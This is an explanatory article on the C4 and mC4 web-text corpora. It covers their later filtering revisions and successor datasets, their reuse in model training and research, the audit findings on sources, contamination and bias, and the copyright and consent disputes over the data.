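Chung and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from 70% to 95% for mC4 version 3.1.0, which includes pages crawled up to August 2022. They dropped blocklist terms that had been removing more than 10% of a language's pages, which more than doubled the Chinese section. They also kept a random 0.1% of pages with listed words so that every term would appear in the training data at least occasionally, which should help models with tasks such as detecting abuse.

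According to TensorFlow's catalogue, the release draws on 86 snapshots and has about 9 billion pages with a language label. The catalogue also lists 3.65 billion pages marked "und", for undetermined, which are included in the full download. Some sections changed much more than others.

| Language | Pages in the first release | Pages in version 3.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3,067 million | 3,929 million |
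| Chinese | 55 million | 215 million |
| Indonesian | 70 million | 19 million |
| Marathi | 7.8 million | 4.6 million |
| Welsh | 4.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Luxembourgish | 2.7 million | 0.9 million |

The fall in Luxembourgish looks like a success, given how much of that text was not language. The fall in Indonesian is more worrying. Indonesian closely resembles Malay, which also shrank by almost two-thirds, and cld3 may rarely distinguish the two with 95% confidence. If so, the stricter threshold removed a lot of good text.

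Chung and colleagues checked several hundred pages and found clearly fewer mislabelled ones, but they did not repeat the full audit. In a direct comparison, the new data raised the XNLI average only from 77.6 to 77.7. XNLI is a weak test of the cleaning, though, because it doesn't cover Welsh, Luxembourgish or Marathi.

### What replaced it

Some later corpora started from mC4. CulturaX, which covers 167 languages, combined it with OSCAR, another collection drawn from Common Crawl, and cleaned both again. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) instead built FineWeb2 from the raw pages of 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The dataset has 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script, and excludes English, which FineWeb covers.

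FineWeb2 sets a separate confidence threshold for each language. Its language classifier, GlotLID, has about 1,880 labels, including some for common kinds of noise. For each language, Penedo and colleagues took the median of the classifier's confidence scores, subtracted one standard deviation, and limited the result to between 0.3 and 0.9. When they trained models on data filtered at different thresholds, Arabic and Russian did best above 0.8 and Swahili at around 0.3, so mC4's uniform threshold of 0.7 was too loose for some languages and too strict for others.

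They adapted the quality filters in a similar way, using statistics from each language's Wikipedia where one existed. For small languages, they also checked for the arithmetic problem by listing words common in one language but rare in others, then measuring how many documents contained none of them. In about a third of the languages, more than 10% of documents contained none, and they removed those documents unless the web address indicated the right language.

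Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb2 with mC4, CulturaX and other multilingual datasets by training small models on each, one language at a time. FineWeb2 gave the best results in 11 of 14 languages, including some that were not used to design it. Datasets built by hand for a single language sometimes beat it.

However, better filtering can't make up for the shortage of online text in many languages. Only 203 of the 1,868 sections have at least 10,000 documents, the minimum that mC4 required. In 70% of all the sections, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

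Another way to get more text is to use sources other than Common Crawl. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a corpus of about 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages, taken partly from the Internet Archive. Its successor, *HPLT 3.0* (2025), describes its corpus as the largest multilingual resource of its type, and the project is preparing a fourth and final release.

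By 2026, developers were also replacing hand-written rules with judgements by language models. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) presents GigaLekh, a Hindi corpus of about 90 billion tokens built on FineWeb2's methods. Its developers had a large model rate documents for educational value and toxicity, then trained small classifiers on those ratings to score the whole corpus. Repeating this for every language is expensive, and small languages have little text to train on. A classifier that worked across languages would help, but *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically measured how well such classifiers transfer between language families.

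## Where C4 was reused and what was found in it

C4 spread once other researchers could download the Allen Institute for AI's copy instead of paying to run Google's script. OpenAI had filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release the result, as Dodge and colleagues noted with regret. C4 was therefore one of the few large English web corpora that a university lab could download.

### An ingredient in larger mixtures

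Google trained the Switch Transformer (2021), a model with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, on C4 alone. After that, developers mostly combined C4 with other datasets. The shares below come from the developers' papers and, for RedPajama, from its token counts.

| Model or corpus | Developer | C4's share | Largest other ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | DeepMind | 10% | DeepMind's own web crawl, 48% |
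| LaMDA (2022) | Google | 12.5% | Public dialogue, 50% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | DeepMind | 10% | DeepMind's own web crawl, 45% |
| LLaMA (2023) | Meta | 15% | Other Common Crawl text, 67% |
| RedPajama (2023) | Together | About 15% | Other Common Crawl text, 73% |

C4 made up 10% of the training data for both Gopher and Chinchilla, but the amount of text differed greatly. Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens, of which about 30 billion came from C4, a small part of the corpus. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its 10% covered most of C4. The larger LLaMA models trained on all of C4 about once.

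Meta added C4 to LLaMA's training data even though it already had plenty of Common Crawl text. It said that in early experiments, models did better with several differently filtered versions of the crawl. RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, therefore included C4 too. The Allen Institute for AI also included C4 in Dolma, its corpus of about 3 trillion tokens.

How much C4 went into later commercial models is mostly unknown. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives no details of how the company built its training set. The New York Times (2023) cites this omission in its copyright complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft.

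T5 was also used in image generators, which need a way to turn a written prompt into numbers. Google's Imagen (2022) used T5's encoder, the half that reads text, with its parameters frozen. Imagen's developers found that enlarging this encoder improved the pictures more than enlarging the part that draws them. Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) combined T5 with two smaller encoders trained on captioned images. When its developers asked people to compare pictures made with and without T5, the pictures looked equally good, but the version without T5 won only 38% of comparisons on spelling words inside the image.

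### A standard material for experiments

Google ran the first experiments on C4. When Raffel and colleagues tested the effect of repeated data, performance fell more on some tasks than on GLUE and less on others.

| Passes over the text | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 71.36 | 80.88 | 39.82 |
| 64 | 72.03 | 80.97 | 39.74 |
| 256 | 69.97 | 79.78 | 39.71 |
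| 1,024 | 64.76 | 76.27 | 39.56 |
| 4,096 | 59.29 | 70.92 | 38.84 |

Sixty-four passes did no measurable harm (the small gain on SuperGLUE is probably noise), but 4,096 passes lowered the score by 12 points. Translation into French got only slightly worse, perhaps because the model then trained on many translated sentences and depended less on what it had learned before. The models trained on the smallest samples also became unusually good at predicting those samples, which suggests they had memorised them.

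Repeating the training text 64 times is not safe in general. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports about 400 training runs, many of them on C4, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. About four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but further passes added less and less. These models predicted the next token, and their prediction error was measured directly. T5 instead filled in a different random set of gaps on each pass, and Google's researchers scored it after further training on each task, which can hide the effects of weaker pretraining.

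C4 also contained unintended repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence of wedding-decoration filler more than 60,000 times, although Google had already checked the corpus for duplicates. The sentence presumably survived because the text around it varied from page to page. They looked for near-identical pages, which made up about 3% of the corpus, and for any exact run of 50 or more tokens that occurred twice, wherever it began. More than 4% of the validation pages had a near-copy in the training text, so a model could score well on them partly by having memorized that text.

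They then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without these duplicates. When given no prompt, the model trained on ordinary C4 copied over 1% of its output word for word from the corpus. Removing the duplicates cut that about tenfold without making the model worse at predicting text. This finding applies to privacy and copyright as much as to quality.

Other work uses C4 simply as a convenient source of ordinary prose. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) used news-like passages from it as prompts. The paper's method randomly splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each word and nudges the model towards green. Someone who knows how to reproduce the split can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, T tokens of human text should contain about T/2 green tokens, and the test statistic is z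 = (G − T/2) / √(T/4), where G is the number found. A 200-token passage with 140 green tokens gives z = 5.7, which human text would almost never reach by chance. With a threshold of z = 4 and a moderate nudge, the test detected about 98% of watermarked passages and flagged none of the human ones.

Compressing a model takes even less text. GPTQ (2022) is a method for storing a model's parameters in 3 or 4 bits instead of 16, and it chooses how to round them based on how the model responds to typical input. For that input, its developers used 128 random passages from C4, about 262,000 tokens in all, and they compressed a 175-billion-parameter model in roughly four hours on one graphics processor. They chose C4 because it was generic, so the compression would not rely on text specific to the tests.

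Researchers also regularly use C4 to compare optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. In *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Morwani and colleagues trained models on C4 with several optimizers and found that all except the simplest did about equally well. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues trained on newer data but still tested how well each model predicted C4 text. The best alternatives trained small models about 1.4 times as fast as the usual optimizer, but were only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The 2025 experiment with 4chan posts used C4 as a clean base, to which the researchers added measured amounts of the posts.

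Because C4 never changes, researchers can compare a new result with one from years before. It is also useful as a sample of the web from April 2019, when hardly anybody was publishing text written by language models. But many models have now trained on C4, which makes it a poor test of how a finished commercial model handles unfamiliar text.

### What auditors found

Google's patent site supplies more of C4's tokens than any other website, and a second patent site is in the top ten. Dodge and colleagues also found Wikipedia, newspapers, open-access journals and the document-sharing site Scribd among the 25 largest sources. The US military's .mil sites contributed 33.9 million tokens from 58,394 pages.

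Some of C4's patent text is machine-translated. Google's site translates foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of C4's patents come from offices that require another language. That is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, since some offices also accept translations from applicants. Older patents may have gone through both character recognition, to convert scanned pages into text, and machine translation, each of which adds errors. C4's rules don't catch these errors, because a sentence that contains them can still end with the punctuation the rules require.

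The audit also estimated where the pages came from. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3% led to servers in the United States. India, with the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria 0.03%. A Nigerian newspaper may well use a server in the US, so these figures surely understate such countries, but the gap of three thousand to one between the US and Nigeria is hard to explain by hosting alone.

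C4 also contained test questions from benchmarks. Dodge and colleagues searched it for exact matches with test examples, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Such contamination matters most when the answers are present too, because a model can then reproduce them.

| Test | What they searched for | Found in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| TIFU, short summaries | Answer | 24.9% |
| XSum, news summaries | Answer | 15.5% |
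| LAMA Google-RE, factual recall | Completed sentence | 5.7% |
| TIFU, long summaries | Answer | 1.9% |
| QNLI | Source sentence | 53.6% |
| QNLI | Question | 1.8% |

The highest and lowest rates of input contamination both come from QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Its sentences come from Wikipedia, which C4 contains, but its questions appear in C4 far less often, so the 53.6% rate looks worse than it is. The search also found no case where someone had uploaded a whole test with its answers. Contamination of the summaries is more serious. Short summaries match more often, and some of those matches may be coincidental, but the XSum matches were not trivial sentences. The audit did not measure how much any of this contamination raised a model's score.

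The researchers also looked for a link between C4 and a model's ethnic bias. They gave UnifiedQA, a descendant of T5, 294,000 questions that forced a choice between two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's. These results are consistent with the model learning the bias from C4, but UnifiedQA had other training too, and a proper test would require training a second model on altered text.

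C4 reached a general audience in April 2023, when Schaul, Chen and Tiku of the Washington Post ranked its sites in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart*. The top three sites were Google's patent site, Wikipedia and Scribd. Two sites in the top hundred held copies of state voter registrations, and b-ok.org, a notorious market for pirated e-books, ranked 190th. The reporters also found more than 200 million copyright symbols in the corpus. The title overstates the link to ChatGPT, since OpenAI has never said that it used C4. Site owners could look up their own pages in the ranking, and the debate shifted from what the corpus contained to whether they had agreed to be included.

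### Consent, and the copies already made

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, measured how the restrictions website owners placed on their content had changed. It covered the sites behind C4 and two other corpora, and looked at both their terms of service and their robots.txt, a file that sets out which pages crawlers may visit. Within about a year, robots.txt rules had come to bar AI crawlers completely from about 5% of C4's tokens, and from 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. This gap leaves a lot of room for dispute, because crawlers can read robots.txt automatically but cannot easily interpret terms of service.

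At least one lawsuit names C4. In February 2025 a group of publishers including Condé Nast, the Atlantic and Forbes sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, alleging that it trained its models on C4 and that many of the articles at issue are in the corpus. One of their examples is a *Newsday* article from January 2019, which Cohere's chatbot reproduced on request. The article is in C4, but the chatbot's record dated its copy to December 2021, more than two years after the C4 crawl. That copy must have come from somewhere else, so the example is evidence that Cohere copied the article, but not that it got the article from C4.

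In November 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the publishers' direct infringement claim over what Cohere's models produce, according to Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere’s AI Training Advances* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether training on C4 is itself unlawful. Both sides have until 18 December 2026 to ask for a decision without trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026).

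In their case against OpenAI, The New York Times's lawyers cited the audit of C4 because the newspaper could not inspect GPT-3's filtered Common Crawl text, which had a 60% weight in that model's training. In the audit, nytimes.com ranks third with 100 million tokens, counting the two Wikipedia addresses as one. This is good evidence that the newspaper is prominent in Common Crawl, though its text makes up only about 0.06% of C4. The parties presented their arguments for a ruling to the judge in September 2026, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

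By then publishers were also objecting to the archive itself. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a US trade group, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting and storing its members' work. In June a second group, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop taking its members' content and delete what it holds (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). The group argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so Common Crawl should have asked permission first. It also questions whether Common Crawl honours the removals it has agreed to. The Atlantic had reported in November 2025 that New York Times articles were still in the archive after such an agreement.

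Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment on the June letter, but he had answered the earlier report in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), where he denied misleading publishers or going behind paywalls. He wrote that Common Crawl cannot edit its WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher objects, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, but anyone who downloads the old file still gets the article. Common Crawl could presumably publish replacement files, so its position is based on archival principle as well as engineering.

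Deleting pages from Common Crawl's archive would not remove them from C4. If a newspaper blocked Common Crawl's crawler in 2023, the crawler would stop collecting its pages from the next visit on. The newspaper's 2019 articles would remain in the April 2019 snapshot, in the C4 files that the Allen Institute made from it, on the disks of everyone who has downloaded those files, and to some extent in the parameters of models trained on them. Different people and organizations hold these copies, and none of them is notified when another deletes something.

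Common Crawl has published the legal opt-out requests it received, partly because many users of its data did not know about them. C4 users could fairly easily remove the pages covered by such a list, since every page in the corpus carries its web address, but doing so is voluntary. It would also produce a slightly different corpus each time, which is a problem for researchers who want C4 because it stays the same.

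### Bigger corpora, and different ways to choose

C4 is now small for a training corpus, with about a hundredth of FineWeb's tokens, but it held up surprisingly well for its age. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained identical 7-billion-parameter models on several public corpora and averaged each model's scores on 22 tasks. The model trained on C4 averaged 34.2, compared with 35.3 for RedPajama and 36.9 for RefinedWeb, a much larger Common Crawl corpus from 2023.

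The bigger improvement came from using a trained model to choose the pages. To build their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, the same researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise text resembling good answers to questions, and kept only the top tenth of pages. FineWeb-Edu similarly filtered pages by ratings of educational value. Google's hand-written rules did not involve this kind of quality judgement.

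Nvidia tried to recover some of that loss with Nemotron-CC. Its developers combined several classifiers, had a language model rewrite pages, and stopped applying the usual hand-written filters to pages the classifiers rated highly, because those filters were discarding good text. The Common Pile (2025), whose developers include Raffel, contains only public-domain and openly licensed text. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA 1 and 2 models of the same size.

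| Corpus | Size | Main way of choosing text |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (2019) | 156 billion tokens | Hand-written rules |
| FineWeb (2024) | 15 trillion tokens | Hand-written rules, each tested by training models |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | 1.3 trillion tokens | Classifier for educational value |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | 3.8 trillion tokens | Classifier for useful answers |
| Nemotron-CC (2024) | 6.3 trillion tokens | Several classifiers, plus 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text |
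| Common Pile (2025) | 8 terabytes | Licence, then filtering |

C4's rules could only delete text, so making the corpus cleaner also made it smaller. Developers now hope to clean data without shrinking it, as is clear from the title of *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (2026).
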